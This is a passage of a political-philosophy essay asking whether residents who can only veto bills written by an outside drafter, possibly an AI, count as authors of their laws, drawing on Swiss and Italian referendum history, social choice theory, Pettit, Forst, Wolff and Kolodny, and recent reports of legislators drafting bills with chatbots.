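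Italy's turnout rule makes it sensible for many opponents of repeal to stay at home. Suppose that 45 per cent of the electorate wants to repeal a law and will vote, 20 per cent wants to keep it, and the rest don't care. If the 20 per cent vote, turnout is 65 per cent and they lose. If they stay at home, turnout is 45 per cent and they win. Supporters of repeal can then succeed only by turning out half the electorate on their own, which is roughly what St Gallen required in 1831. In both systems abstention helps the legislature's laws survive, although St Gallen counted absent voters in favour of new laws and Italy's rule protects existing ones.

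Moeckli argues that votes count as direct democracy only if citizens can call them against the will of the political majority, as they can in Italy. But he also argues that high turnout requirements are incompatible with direct democracy as a routine procedure, and Italy's record supports this.

### Whether people with a veto ask for more

In parts of Switzerland, people wanted the initiative, the power to propose laws, before they had tried a veto. Diog demanded it in St Gallen before anybody there had a veto, and Vaud adopted it without trying a veto first. Events in Rural Basel fit the opposite order fairly well: people tried a veto, found it inadequate and then demanded the power to propose. So the veto did not create the demand for the initiative. Opponents of the initiative were prepared to grant only a veto, which failed to satisfy people who had wanted more from the beginning.

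Citizens may have wanted more than a veto because they were used to making proposals in their local assemblies and noticed that they couldn't do so in cantonal politics. Lilian Tomn, who edited the English translation of Deploige's book, pointed out that the Swiss had been legislating in these assemblies for some five hundred years. In most communes in the German-speaking cantons, any citizen could stand up and move a proposal. Party tactics also added to the demand. Deploige remarked that an opposition would put "extension of the rights of the people" at the head of its programme to attract anyone with a grievance, and that governments sometimes did the same because they expected to be in opposition soon.

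Italy gives weaker evidence. Campaigners there have used partial repeal to get new rules, which suggests they would like to write laws themselves. Citizens can also submit a bill to parliament with 50,000 signatures, but parliament doesn't have to vote on it. In 2019 the lower house approved a constitutional amendment that would have put some of these bills to a popular vote. The parties then in government proposed it, and it never became law.

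The Swiss also had a route to the initiative that the town's residents would lack. They elected assemblies that wrote it into new cantonal constitutions, and then voted for those constitutions. No canton's citizens gained it by using a veto. The town's residents could get it only from the drafter, and refusing road charges would pressure the drafter only if it needed a road charge as badly as Geneva's Small Council needed its syndics.

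## Theories that ask citizens to control laws rather than write them

The Swiss democrats who refused to settle for a veto assumed that a people has definite wishes about its laws and loses something if it can't put them to a vote. But the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that most voters have only vague impulses about public policy, which party propaganda stirs up and redirects. Schumpeter also argued, as Pettit (2015) points out in *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, that even if voters had clear views, party managers competing for office could turn the same views into many different policies. The only control Schumpeter allowed voters was to refuse to re-elect their leaders.

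If Schumpeter was right, the popular initiative mostly gives power to whoever can afford to collect the signatures. But he conceded that people think more clearly about matters close to home. The cleaner who drives in at five, for example, has a definite opinion about the road charge, which she formed without a party's help.

### Majorities that go round in circles

William Riker, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), but the problem he identified arises even if all voters know exactly what they want. Suppose the town has three residents who each rank three options.

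| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who lives on the main road | road charge | lorry ban | present rules |
| Ben, who drives to work | lorry ban | present rules | road charge |
| Clara, whose shop needs deliveries | present rules | road charge | lorry ban |

Anna and Clara prefer the charge to the lorry ban. Anna and Ben prefer the lorry ban to the present rules. Ben and Clara prefer the present rules to the charge. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a circle, so whatever the town adopts, two of the three residents would rather have something else.

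If the town votes in two rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. If the charge faces the lorry ban first, it wins and then loses to the present rules, but if the lorry ban faces the present rules first, the town ends up with the charge. Residents may also vote tactically. Anna favours the charge, but when it faces the lorry ban first, she can see that it would lose the next round, so she votes for the lorry ban, which then beats the present rules. Anyone reading the results would wrongly conclude that most residents prefer a lorry ban to a charge.

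A different way of counting votes would not solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking meets four conditions that look modest:

- it works for every possible set of rankings;
- it ranks one option above another if everybody does;
- it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two;
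- no single person dictates the result.

Riker concluded that the winner of a vote depends on the voting method as well as the voters, so the result has no special claim to be the will of the people. Dowding (2006) explains in *Can Populism Be Defended* that Riker meant results were arbitrary in this sense, not that they were random.

Riker thought elections were still worth having because they let voters throw out officials who had done badly. He called this "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", a phrase DBx (2021) quotes with approval in *Quotation of the Day*. Voters don't have to agree on what they dislike about an official or what they want instead. Officials who fear dismissal will try not to be oppressive or wasteful, as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones.

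The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, a sympathetic review of Riker's book, makes clear that the argument also covers referendums. A yes-or-no vote on one bill can't produce a cycle, because it has only two options, but somebody has to choose the bill. Ben and Clara would refuse a charge today, but a patient drafter could still get it by passing the lorry ban first and then replacing it with the charge, much as a series of majority votes gave Northside nearly all the money.

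Ingham (2013) describes two common replies to Riker. The political theorist Gerry Mackie develops one at length in *Democracy Defended* (2003), where he denies that cycles are frequent or unavoidable. People's rankings tend to resemble one another. If all three residents thought of the options as running from mild to strict, Clara would put the lorry ban second, and it would beat both alternatives. The other reply is that deliberation can prevent cycles, perhaps by getting people to see the options in this way. But deliberation could also start a cycle, for example if residents first learn at a public meeting how much the shops depend on lorries.

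Mackie also asks why officials would behave well for fear of an election whose result is arbitrary. Dowding answers that officials only need to be more likely to lose if they govern badly. That seems correct, but it concedes a point to Mackie, because if elections can pick out bad government fairly reliably, then votes are some evidence of what people want, or at least of what they will not put up with.

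### Living without a master

In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that people's preferences are too messy and too easy to manipulate for a mass democracy to carry out a common will. But he denies that this leaves them with no control over their government, and he thinks their freedom depends on that control.

Pettit belongs to a republican tradition that he traces back to Rome, in which a person is free if she isn't subject to anyone else's uncontrolled power. He calls this "freedom as non-domination." Even a slave with a kind master is unfree in this sense, an idea that Gregory's reading of Kant also started from. But interference doesn't always make a person unfree. Ulysses' sailors interfered with him when they held him to the mast, but on terms he had laid down. Berlin thought every law takes away some freedom, whoever makes it,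 whereas Pettit thinks a law that people control together can leave them as free as Ulysses was.

Supporters of the American colonists used this idea against the British Parliament. The chemist Joseph Priestley complained that when its members taxed the Americans, they lightened their own taxes rather than taxing themselves. Even mild taxes were a grievance if the people paying had no control over them. A drafter in the capital who never pays the town's road charge is in much the same position as those members, except that the residents can reject his bills.

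Like Pettit, Rousseau wanted people to live without masters, but according to Spector, Pettit calls Rousseau's republicanism "populist" and complains that it gave citizens no right of resistance. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, traces the problem to writers such as Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who reacted to religious war by calling for a single sovereign above the ordinary law. Later writers put the people in the king's place and kept the idea that nothing should check the sovereign. Pettit prefers the older model of the Roman republic, where the consuls took the initiative but needed the senate's support, and the tribunes could veto what they did. A Roman citizen could at least turn to a tribune, while a citizen who loses every vote in Rousseau's assembly has nobody to appeal to.

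### Authors and editors

Pettit thinks that a government should follow public reasons, the considerations that people in a society accept as relevant when they argue about policy, even if they weigh them differently. A government can fail by overlooking a policy that these reasons support, as when nobody at the town hall thinks of exempting workers who start before the first bus. It can also fail by adopting a policy that these reasons don't support, because a majority or a well-connected few have shaped it to suit themselves.

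In Pettit's theory, elections remedy oversights, since parties compete to find policies that people will want. He calls this the people's authorial role. Contestation remedies bad policies, as individuals and groups challenge a decision and try to get the government to amend or drop it. He calls this the editorial role and compares it to a newspaper editor's work. An editor shares responsibility for the articles she leaves alone, because she could have stopped them. Writers who know what she dislikes avoid it. Sometimes she rejects a piece, or negotiates changes until she is almost its co-author.

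The comparison helps explain when silence counts as control. An editor's silence counts because she reads the paper and can easily send an article back. St Gallen counted silence as acceptance even though citizens may never have heard of a law and could stop it only by getting half the canton to turn out.

Pettit describes Harrington's popular assembly as having editorial power. By that standard the town's residents are editors too. But Pettit's own editors have many more ways to intervene:

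- People can appeal to courts, tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against officials.
- They can write to newspapers, demonstrate or, in serious cases, resort to civil disobedience.
- A parliamentary opposition can question the government on their behalf, and so can campaigning groups, which Pettit considers probably more important.
- A constitution can do some of the work in advance by protecting rights, requiring laws to pass two chambers or making officials publish their reasons.

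Pettit (2024) later added devices for choosing officials to his list of the ways in which citizens control a government.

Most of these channels depend on argument, so they work only if the government has to explain itself and people trust someone to judge the dispute fairly. A resident who votes no can stop the double charge before six but can't require the drafter to defend it. She also doesn't have to persuade a judge, which is an advantage if the judges are bad.

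Contestation can produce new laws. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that Victorian governments improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships after newspapers exposed abuses and the public grew angry. MacDonagh thought ministers acted because they feared looking indifferent, and that the election of reformers had little to do with it. But those ministers had to face Parliament and, eventually, voters, and a drafter with a permanent post might find public anger easier to ignore.

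Pettit doesn't want citizens to write laws by referendum, and his main reason is different from Riker's. Suppose three residents vote on whether the town should run a free bus, whether the bus would require a road charge to fund it, and whether to have a road charge. Anna wants the bus, thinks the town can afford it without a charge, and opposes the charge. Ben opposes both the bus and the charge, but thinks the bus would require one. Clara answers yes to all three. A two-to-one majority then supports the bus, a second agrees that it requires a charge, and a third rejects the charge.

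The town's decisions contradict each other, although no individual voter's views do. A committee could notice this and reconsider, but Pettit thinks an entire people is too large and loosely organised to do so. Nobody could then challenge the people's decisions by argument, because they would not rest on a coherent set of reasons. Pettit compares such a people to the wind and the weather. He exaggerates, since the Swiss often vote on laws without this result. Switzerland also has a parliament that can resolve inconsistencies between votes, which suggests that referendums need such an institution alongside them, not that they should be rare.

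The editorial role has drawn several criticisms. A post on Oxford University's politics blog describes Pettit's republic as very similar to the one in the *Federalist Papers*, essays of the 1780s defending the United States Constitution, whose writers wanted to protect the people from their own errors. Others think that so many checks lead to gridlock, which Pettit tries to rebut in *Dispersing Power within the State*. Austrup (2024), in *Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation*, agrees that citizens need more power to contest decisions that favour a rich minority, but argues that they also need more power to make laws. Reiter, in *The Authorship Principle*, goes further and defines democracy as collective authorship, so that even elected representatives separate citizens from lawmaking.

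Austrup's position is the hardest for Pettit to dismiss because it follows from Pettit's own distinction. If the rich have captured the parties, elections will miss policies that would help everyone else, and the power to challenge bad decisions does little about laws that nobody proposes.

### Influence and direction

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit put less weight on challenges to particular decisions and asked what all of a people's influence achieves together. He distinguished mere influence from control, which is influence that also gives a process the direction one wants. In his example, a man who stands in a busy road junction waving his arms influences the traffic, since some drivers obey him, some swerve and some sound their horns, but he doesn't control it. A police officer making the same gestures does control it, because the cars go where she sends them.

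The people's influence must therefore push the state in a direction they find acceptable. Pettit's *Democratic control*, a chapter of the book, adds three conditions. Roughly, the influence must be individualized (each citizen has an equal share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on anyone's goodwill) and efficacious (it is strong enough that a citizen can put an unwelcome decision down to bad luck instead of a hostile will).

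Pettit doesn't think the people must choose each policy. In his model, debate over many years produces shared norms about what a government may do and how it may decide. These norms rule out most of the policies it might otherwise consider. He compares the people to a cowboy who rides behind his cattle and acts only if one strays.

A veto also works by ruling things out, but in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the residents' veto gives some direction only to a drafter who wants a new law, and none to one who is content with the present charge. Their influence over what he proposes depends on his wanting something from them, so it isn't unconditioned. A bare veto lets them block a new law, but it doesn't let them make him replace an existing one.

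Pettit's own model may have a similar weakness. Ingham (2015) argues in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* that Pettit promises a direction that every citizen willing to live on equal terms with others is disposed to accept, but that Pettit's model provides only a direction that breaks none of the norms they all share. A policy could pass that test even if every citizen rejected it, each because of a norm that some of the others don't hold.

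Ingham shows that such a government can also respond perversely when people change their minds. His example can be applied to a town council with three options for charging people to drive in: £5 for everyone, £5 for everyone except low-paid workers, who enter free, or £5 that doubles before six. The council likes the double charge best and the equal charge least. Two residents accept that nobody should pay extra for driving early, so the council can't double the charge and instead lets low-paid workers in free. One of them objects because she also believes that everyone should pay the same.

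Then she replaces both of her norms with a single new one, that low-paid workers should drive in free. She now approves of what the council is doing. But the residents no longer share the norm against charging early drivers more, so the council is free to double the charge and does so.

Ingham proves that this is a general problem. If there are at least three options, a government that respects every shared norm and never responds perversely in this way must always follow the norms of one particular citizen. He doesn't think this refutes Pettit, because the ban on perverse responses is the easiest requirement to give up. Still, his example shows a limit of controlling a government only by ruling options out, since the resident could agree with the council's policy but had no way to tell the council to continue it.

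### A veto that needs a reason

The German philosopher Rainer Forst, a former student of Habermas, argues in *The Right to Justification* (2007, English translation 2012) that every person has a basic moral right to adequate reasons for the norms that others want to impose on her. The reasons must be reciprocal, which means that no one may claim for herself what she denies to others, or assume that they share her values and interests. They must also be general, which means that whoever gives them must take account of the objections of everyone the norm affects.

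Each person therefore has a kind of veto over any norm that nobody can justify to her in this way. Forst regards this veto as qualified, because an objection counts only if it is itself reciprocal and general. Suppose the double charge before six comes to a vote. The cleaner objects that it makes her pay more than a shopper for a journey she can't make by bus, and the town has no answer she should have to accept. A lawyer objects that he drives in early to get the best parking space. Each has one vote, but only the cleaner has a veto in Forst's sense, and she keeps it even if she loses the vote by 9,999 to one.

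The residents' institutional veto belongs to a majority, which can refuse a bill for a bad reason or for none, and its refusal takes effect at once. Forst's veto belongs to each person and has no effect until some institution recognises it. Forst's veto also applies to existing rules, whereas voting down a bill leaves them in force. In Forst's account, the old charge needs a justification as much as a new one does, and the cleaner can demand one even if nobody has proposed a change.

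If an official decides whether an objection is reciprocal and general, that official is in the position of Kant's ruler, who consults an imaginary people in private. Forst answers that nobody may decide this alone, and that justice first requires institutions in which those subject to the rules can demand reasons, challenge them and help to settle the result. People must help to produce the justifications as well as receive them. Many arguments in real institutions will still end with a vote, and some losers will go on believing, perhaps correctly, that the majority ignored a valid veto.

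### What a veto would cost

Riker would object that the town's residents can't get rid of the drafter. He would accept that they never write a law, since he thought no electorate could do so in any meaningful sense. But his veto is a vote against officials, meant to make them afraid of losing their jobs, and a drafter whose bill fails can write another. Schumpeter would have the same complaint, because he defined democracy by competition for office and the drafter has no rivals. Either might accept the arrangement if the residents could vote to replace the drafter every few years. But then nobody could honestly tell the residents that the laws were their own work, and Rousseau or Habermas would regard that as giving up the point of self-legislation.

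Pettit doesn't require citizens to draft laws, but he asks for more than a vote on the drafter. He allows unelected officials, such as auditors and central bankers, to represent the people if they work under a tight brief that the people ultimately control. A drafter might hold such a post if the residents could set his brief, see his reasons and take complaints to someone independent. The right to refuse his bills would then be a useful last resort. Without the other powers, the residents would depend on his goodwill for every improvement to the law. Pettit's republicans call that having a master, even if he is kind and the residents can refuse his bills.

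Forst could not accept a bare veto on any terms, because it lets the drafter leave the cleaner's question unanswered. Residents might not need to write the bills, but each would need a way to make the drafter justify the rules, including existing ones, and to get them changed if he couldn't. That would be a right to demand laws as well as refuse them, which the veto-only role excludes by definition.

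## The objection that citizens never write their laws anyway

Most people in today's democracies have a weak claim to be authors of their laws by the standards of Habermas, Pettit or Forst. Suppose a national government wants to charge drivers by the mile. Civil servants in the transport ministry draft the bill. The governing party's leaders decide whether parliament will consider it this year and tell their members how to vote. A citizen who cares about the charge may have voted for that party three years earlier because of its plans for hospitals, or she may not have voted at all. In most countries she can't put her own text to a binding vote, and where she can, she will probably never try.

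The town's residents seem to have more say over their laws than she does, because under ratification power they vote on every bill. A defender of the veto-only role can therefore pose a dilemma. If authorship doesn't require citizens to draft or propose laws, the residents can be authors. If it does, hardly anybody is the author of a law, and it would be odd to reject the town's arrangement for failing a standard that every large state also fails. Either way, a people that replaced its ministries with an outside drafter and gained a vote on each bill would not lose any authorship it actually had.

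### Wolff's single veto

Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), accepted that existing democracies fail the standard, and concluded that nobody has a duty to obey their laws simply because they are laws. He defined authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and obeying as doing what someone says because he says it. A passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders only to avoid confusion isn't obeying, since she would follow another passenger's orders if everyone else were listening to him. Wolff also thought people had a duty to be autonomous, which meant making the final decisions about their own actions. Autonomous citizens must therefore reject the state's claim to authority, unless its commands are somehow their own.

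He found one arrangement that meets this condition, which he called unanimous direct democracy. Everybody votes on every law, and "a single negative vote defeats any motion", so nobody faces a law she voted against. People's interests can still conflict, so a community might unanimously agree on rules for arbitration. A member who later loses a case must accept the result, because the rules came from her own will. Wolff thought such a community could last only if its members shared an all-absorbing ideal, as on some Israeli kibbutzim, or if each was convinced they gained more by cooperating than by leaving.

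So every citizen holds a veto in the only kind of state Wolff considered legitimate. The town's voters hold one only as a majority, so the 4,000 who vote against a road charge can't stop the 6,000 who vote for it. Even an individual veto protects people only from new laws. If everyone once voted for a charge and repeal also needs unanimity, one shopkeeper who likes the charge can keep it in force against everyone else's wishes, and children who grow up under it never voted for it.

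Wolff rejected representation and majority rule, the usual ways of relaxing unanimity. If an election has four issues, with three, four, two and three serious positions on them, there are 72 possible programmes but only a handful of candidates. A deputy who then votes as he thinks best no more expresses the voters' will than a kindly dictator would, and Wolff called the American system of his day "elective guardianship". He agreed that people who promise to accept majority votes are bound by that promise. But they could equally have promised to obey a dictator chosen by lot each day, so the promise doesn't make the laws theirs.

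He cared much less about who drafts. In an appendix, which he meant "a good deal more than half in earnest", he proposed attaching a voting machine to every television set. Committees of experts would recommend and draft measures. Advocates would debate them on every channel for a week, and an official called the Public Dissenter would make sure that unusual opinions got a hearing. On Friday the nation would vote, with a simple majority deciding. Wolff granted that listening to a debate is very different from taking part in one, but he thought this would come immeasurably closer to genuine democracy than any existing country. The town's ratification vote resembles his plan, so his ranking gives the objection real support. (His experts work on commission, however, and nobody in the town can commission the drafter to write anything.)

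The same ranking weakens one half of the dilemma. Every large state misses the standard, but if some systems come closer to self-legislation than others, they don't all fall equally short. The town might fall further short than a parliament does.

### One vote among ten thousand

Part of the objection is that a citizen who votes on laws will almost never change one by voting, whoever drafts them. If 10,001 people vote in the town, one resident's vote decides the result only when the other 10,000 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is about 0.8 per cent. It falls to about 0.1 per cent if each has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, and to roughly 1 in 375,000 at 52 per cent. A resident who has no idea which way opinion leans, and thinks every level of support equally likely, should put the chance at 1 in 10,001.

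This is true, but it doesn't favour a veto over a power to propose, since a vote on a citizens' initiative has the same odds of deciding the result. If anything, it counts against giving people only votes, because some other kinds of influence don't shrink as the electorate grows. The cleaner who points out that the first bus leaves at 5:40 can change a bill on her own if somebody with the power to amend it has to listen.

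### Equal say instead of authorship

One can answer the objection by giving up the claim that citizens write their own laws. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that the case for democracy rests on realizing autonomy or self-government. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) appeals instead to claims against inferiority, which are each person's claims that nobody should stand above her. A democracy helps meet these claims by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence its decisions. The tiny chance of casting a decisive vote is then no longer a problem, because everyone else's chance is just as small and a resident who loses a vote has lost to her equals.

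Ministers and officials have more power than other people, and Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, sets out when they may hold it. Authority over others, such as a flight attendant's or a professor's, is acceptable if it serves reasons that don't depend on the holder's private interests and allows no more discretion than that purpose needs. At the higher levels of the state, citizens must also have equal influence over how officials use their power. Kolodny treats a party's platform as a set of directives that the people give their representatives by electing them. Representatives may try to change people's minds by argument, but if they fail and depart from the directives anyway, the resulting policy isn't democratic, even though it may be correct.

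The town does badly on this test when consultants draft its laws. The residents are equal to one another, but each consultant has far more influence over the road charge than any resident and takes no instructions from them. A lively public debate wouldn't fix this because, as Kolodny points out, an autocrat could allow one and still decide as he thought best.

The test gives a stranger answer when the drafter isn't a person, because Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that replaces its legislature with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Everyone is now equally powerless, so nobody has become anyone's inferior, yet Lovett and Zuehl think the country has lost something of democratic value.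 They compare the algorithm to an old constitution that binds living citizens even though its framers are dead and have no power over anyone. According to Lovett and Zuehl, Kolodny accepts that if such a constitution is a problem, it is only because of its consequences.

Intuitions about a deity's algorithm are weak evidence, and Lovett and Zuehl admit that some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge. Any real system would also have makers and operators, and Kolodny could object to their power. But the old constitution is a familiar case, and people who can't amend a rule from two centuries ago seem to have a complaint, even if the rule is decent. Equality explains why nobody should have more say than anyone else, but not why people should have any say, since a town in which nobody had any would be perfectly equal. Sharp's *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2024) also questions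 whether Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive, and suggests that egalitarians should be open to other ways of reducing the threat of hierarchy.

### Writing a law together

Theorists of shared agency still call citizens authors of their laws, but deny that an author has to bring a law about alone. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argued in 2011 that citizens author what their state does, because it exercises rights that belong to them when it acts. On her account, everyone has a right to freedom, and people can secure it only under a common authority. A democratic state that interprets this right credibly therefore acts on each citizen's authority, whether or not that person agreed to join it. Stilz used the argument to show why citizens must help repair the harm their states do.

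Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, replies with an imaginary Philosopher's Protection Agency. It enrols him against his will, protects him better than the state does, and collects money from him for the service. One day it wrongly decides that his neighbour means to kill him and takes away the neighbour's gun. Steinhoff says he owes the neighbour no compensation, because an agency can act in his interest without acting on his authority. The reply is convincing. If good service were enough, the residents would be authors of any sensible road charge, with or without a vote. (Stilz limits her claim to states that give citizens a voice and a vote, but then the voice and the vote seem to do most of the work.)

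In a later book, which Lovett and Zuehl quote, Stilz asks whether the state's use of force follows its subjects' own views about how they should be governed and who should govern them. This standard is closer to authorship, and the town does not meet it because the residents have no say in who drafts their laws.

Lovett and Zuehl argue that people are joint authors of something when it results in the normal way from an intention they share. They share an intention when each aims for them to do something together, each plans a part that fits with the others' plans, and most will do their part if they expect enough of the others to do theirs. The members of a jazz quartet, for example, are joint authors of a beautiful performance, though none of them controls it. A citizen's vote doesn't have to be decisive either. It contributes to a victory along with thousands of others, and her authorship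 depends on how much the shared intention achieved, not on her own fraction of it.

Lovett and Zuehl give a hypothetical political example in which many Democratic voters in the United States aimed by 1932 to create social security together, and voted for Franklin Roosevelt as their part in doing so. If this led to the law of 1935, those voters were its joint authors, although they had left the drafting to others. Lovett and Zuehl accept that real voters often know too little to make such choices well, and that this limits how far those voters govern themselves. They also accept that people on the losing side are authors of less. But losers can share authorship of the broad policy. Britons who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can all be authors of its existence.

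This is the most persuasive reply to the objection, because it shows how people who never draft anything can still be authors. It also gives some support to the veto-only role, since residents who campaign for the drafter's bill and vote for it share an intention to adopt it, and under ratification power their votes help to cause its adoption. But the residents can act together only on a bill that already exists, whereas the Democrats in the example wanted social security before there was a bill, and their votes caused someone to write one.

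According to Lovett and Zuehl, authorship also requires several options that people regard as decent and that differ in ways they care about. Someone choosing among five hundred nearly identical cereals has little authorship over his breakfast, and neither does someone who becomes an engineer to avoid being shot have much over his career. A take-it-or-leave-it vote can easily fail one of these conditions. Residents who want a £5 charge may have to choose between £2 and £8, which differ a great deal but may both seem unacceptable, or between £4.50 and £5.50, which both seem decent but hardly differ.

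Lovett and Zuehl also consider a small society whose elders make all the decisions but would lose their position if people stopped supporting them. Its members are authors of the fact that the elders rule, but not of what the elders enact, unless they determine that too. The town is the reverse case, since its residents have some influence over each law but none over who drafts it. According to the article *We the People* (2021), whether a whole people acts when its state does depends partly on how much discretion officeholders have. The town's drafter has complete discretion over what to leave out.

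The residents can't change this arrangement either. Chapman (2021) describes a paradox in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*. Citizens can exercise power democratically only through institutions that organize what each of them does, yet they should have the power to change those institutions.

### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont doesn't require citizens to draft laws, but she asks them to do more than vote. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens must be able to make the laws answer to their own judgment. If they have to accept other people's decisions without this ability, they are deferring blindly. She raises this objection against rule by experts and against letting small groups of citizens, chosen by lottery to study a question, decide it for everyone else. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to critics, she says that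 being a democrat means accepting that everyone subject to the law has an equal right to be its co-author.

Some deference is unavoidable. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, objects that if Lafont wants everyone to endorse every law fully, in a sense anything like consensus, no society can achieve it. He adds that people can take account of others' judgment in many reasonable ways without deferring blindly. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* adds that citizens are often quite ignorant of politics because of the division of labor in modern societies. A blog post, *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), defends legislatures chosen by lot and argues that the public could watch and check such a legislature if an elected chamber also had to consider its bills.

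These replies support Lafont's argument as much as they weaken it. A citizen who hasn't read the mileage bill defers to the ministry, but she doesn't defer blindly if she can find out what the bill says, object to it, and get others to reconsider it. Lafont particularly values the right to challenge a law in a constitutional court. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, she values it because it lets citizens reopen public debate on a contested law. One person can bring such a case against a law already in force, so the arithmetic of 10,001 voters doesn't apply.

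Residents who read the drafter's bill and vote it down aren't deferring to him on that bill, but they have to defer to him on every subject he leaves out and on every law they would like to repeal. Better information wouldn't help, because they may already know what he has omitted. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political and reflective senses of blind deference from an informational one, and the residents' deference is blind in the political sense.

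### What ministers and their officials answer to

The objection is right that citizens of existing democracies seldom draft laws, but they have some influence over the people who do. When civil servants write the mileage bill, a minister has told them what it should achieve, and her party probably told voters something about it before the election. Wolff's 72 programmes show how rough the voters' instructions are, but even rough instructions can lead to a bill. If a party wins after promising that night workers will drive free, its ministers have a reason to order a draft that no official had thought of.

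Members of parliament and journalists can then ask the minister why the charge begins at six. She may evade the question, but her opponents can use the evasion against her, and parliament can amend the bill if her answer is poor. The residents can reject the drafter's bill without ever learning why he chose six.

Voters can also dismiss the minister, and the same civil servants will then draft something different for her successor. The philosopher Jean Hampton, quoted in Maliks's *Acting Through Others* (2009), thought that elections only let voters dismiss their rulers. She wrote of elected representatives that "They rule and we do not", but that we can easily depose them at regular intervals. Maliks defends a more generous view, which he finds in Kant, that citizens act through their representatives all the time, as long as public reasoning shapes what the representatives do. Even if Hampton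 is right, voters who regret the mileage charge can replace the government that passed it with one that will repeal it, while residents who regret a road charge have to wait for the drafter to act.

The objection sounds plausible because most people do very little with these powers in an ordinary year. But ministers have to consider what voters could do at the next election, and a few people with a grievance can start the process for everyone else. A parliamentary democracy would give its citizens more control by adding a popular vote on each bill. If it replaced its elections and parliament with these votes, citizens would lose most of their ways of turning a complaint into a law.

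Ministers and civil servants also usually live under the laws they write. The official who drafts the mileage charge pays it when she visits her mother, and her neighbours will tell her what they think of it. This protection is uneven, since a minister with an official car may never notice the charge, and Priestley complained about legislators who taxed people on the other side of an ocean. Reiter proposes a rule that people whom a law doesn't affect should have no binding say over it. That rule would count against the town's consultants as well as any AI system. Residents could instruct, question and replace an AI drafter if the town's rules allowed it, but no rule could make it live under the charge like a resident who pays five pounds to drive to work.

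Rousseau's lawgiver had no such tie to the people either, which Rousseau considered an advantage in the founder of a state. But the lawgiver's work ended once the people adopted his laws. The town's drafter is just as detached and also writes all the later laws.

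## AI systems as lawmakers and citizens with a veto

The town's AI drafter is imaginary, but legislators already use AI systems to draft laws. In the cases so far, people request each draft and decide whether to enact it, so the systems don't control what comes to a vote.

### How legislators use AI now

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance his council had adopted. Rabanos and Spaić report in *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) that he entered a 49-word prompt and within seconds got back a complete bill, including its justifications. He had kept this quiet because he expected the council would otherwise refuse to vote on it. The council's 35 members had all the lawmaking powers that the town's residents lack. They could have amended the bill or asked for a different one, but they adopted a text that came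 entirely from the chatbot.

According to Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the United Arab Emirates indicated in 2025 that it planned to use AI to draft national legislation. Emirati citizens don't vote on laws now, so the plan would give the country's rulers a new way to draft laws without taking a veto away from anyone.

Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel prepare bills for the US House of Representatives. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarises an August 2026 Politico report about the strain on this office. Congressional staff and outside groups now draft legislation with ChatGPT and Claude, and a person who had advised the office said that its lawyers spent longer repairing these drafts than writing the bills from scratch would have taken. The office was already busy, having prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, which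 began in 2023, nearly three times as many as members introduced. As drafting gets easier, it matters more who chooses which drafts a legislature will consider.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University looked for AI-written text in motions, the proposals that members put to the Swedish parliament. Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026) reports that motions with traces of AI rose in four years from a handful to about a tenth of the total. Delaryd's *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (2026) counts around 300 in the last session and says no politician had disclosed it. The researchers also found AI-written text in up to 15 per cent of parliamentary speeches in Britain and Sweden, according to Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026). A voter who asks her representative to explain a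 proposal may therefore be asking for reasons the representative never thought of.

In November 2026 Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, warned members not to let AI replace the legislative process. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that she accepted members using AI to help draft amendments but said that they must remain personally responsible for every decision. Some AI-written amendments had referred to laws that don't exist, and legal experts once needed two days to show that an AI tool had given a member bad advice. Since 2024, parliamentary staff have had to disclose their use of AI, but members don't yet have to do so for speeches or amendments.

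Such mistakes reflect how people use chatbots now, and better systems or more careful checking could remove them. Metsola's point about responsibility would still hold if every draft were perfect, because voters can't dismiss a chatbot as they can a member who chose to support a law. A bill that the Massachusetts senator Barry Finegold drafted with ChatGPT in 2023 included a disclaimer attributing any errors to its human authors.

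### Whether law needs an author with intentions

Many legal philosophers think that a text becomes law because an authority intends it to be law, and that judges interpret it by asking what the authority meant. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models have no intentions, so on this view a statute that a chatbot writes may not be law.

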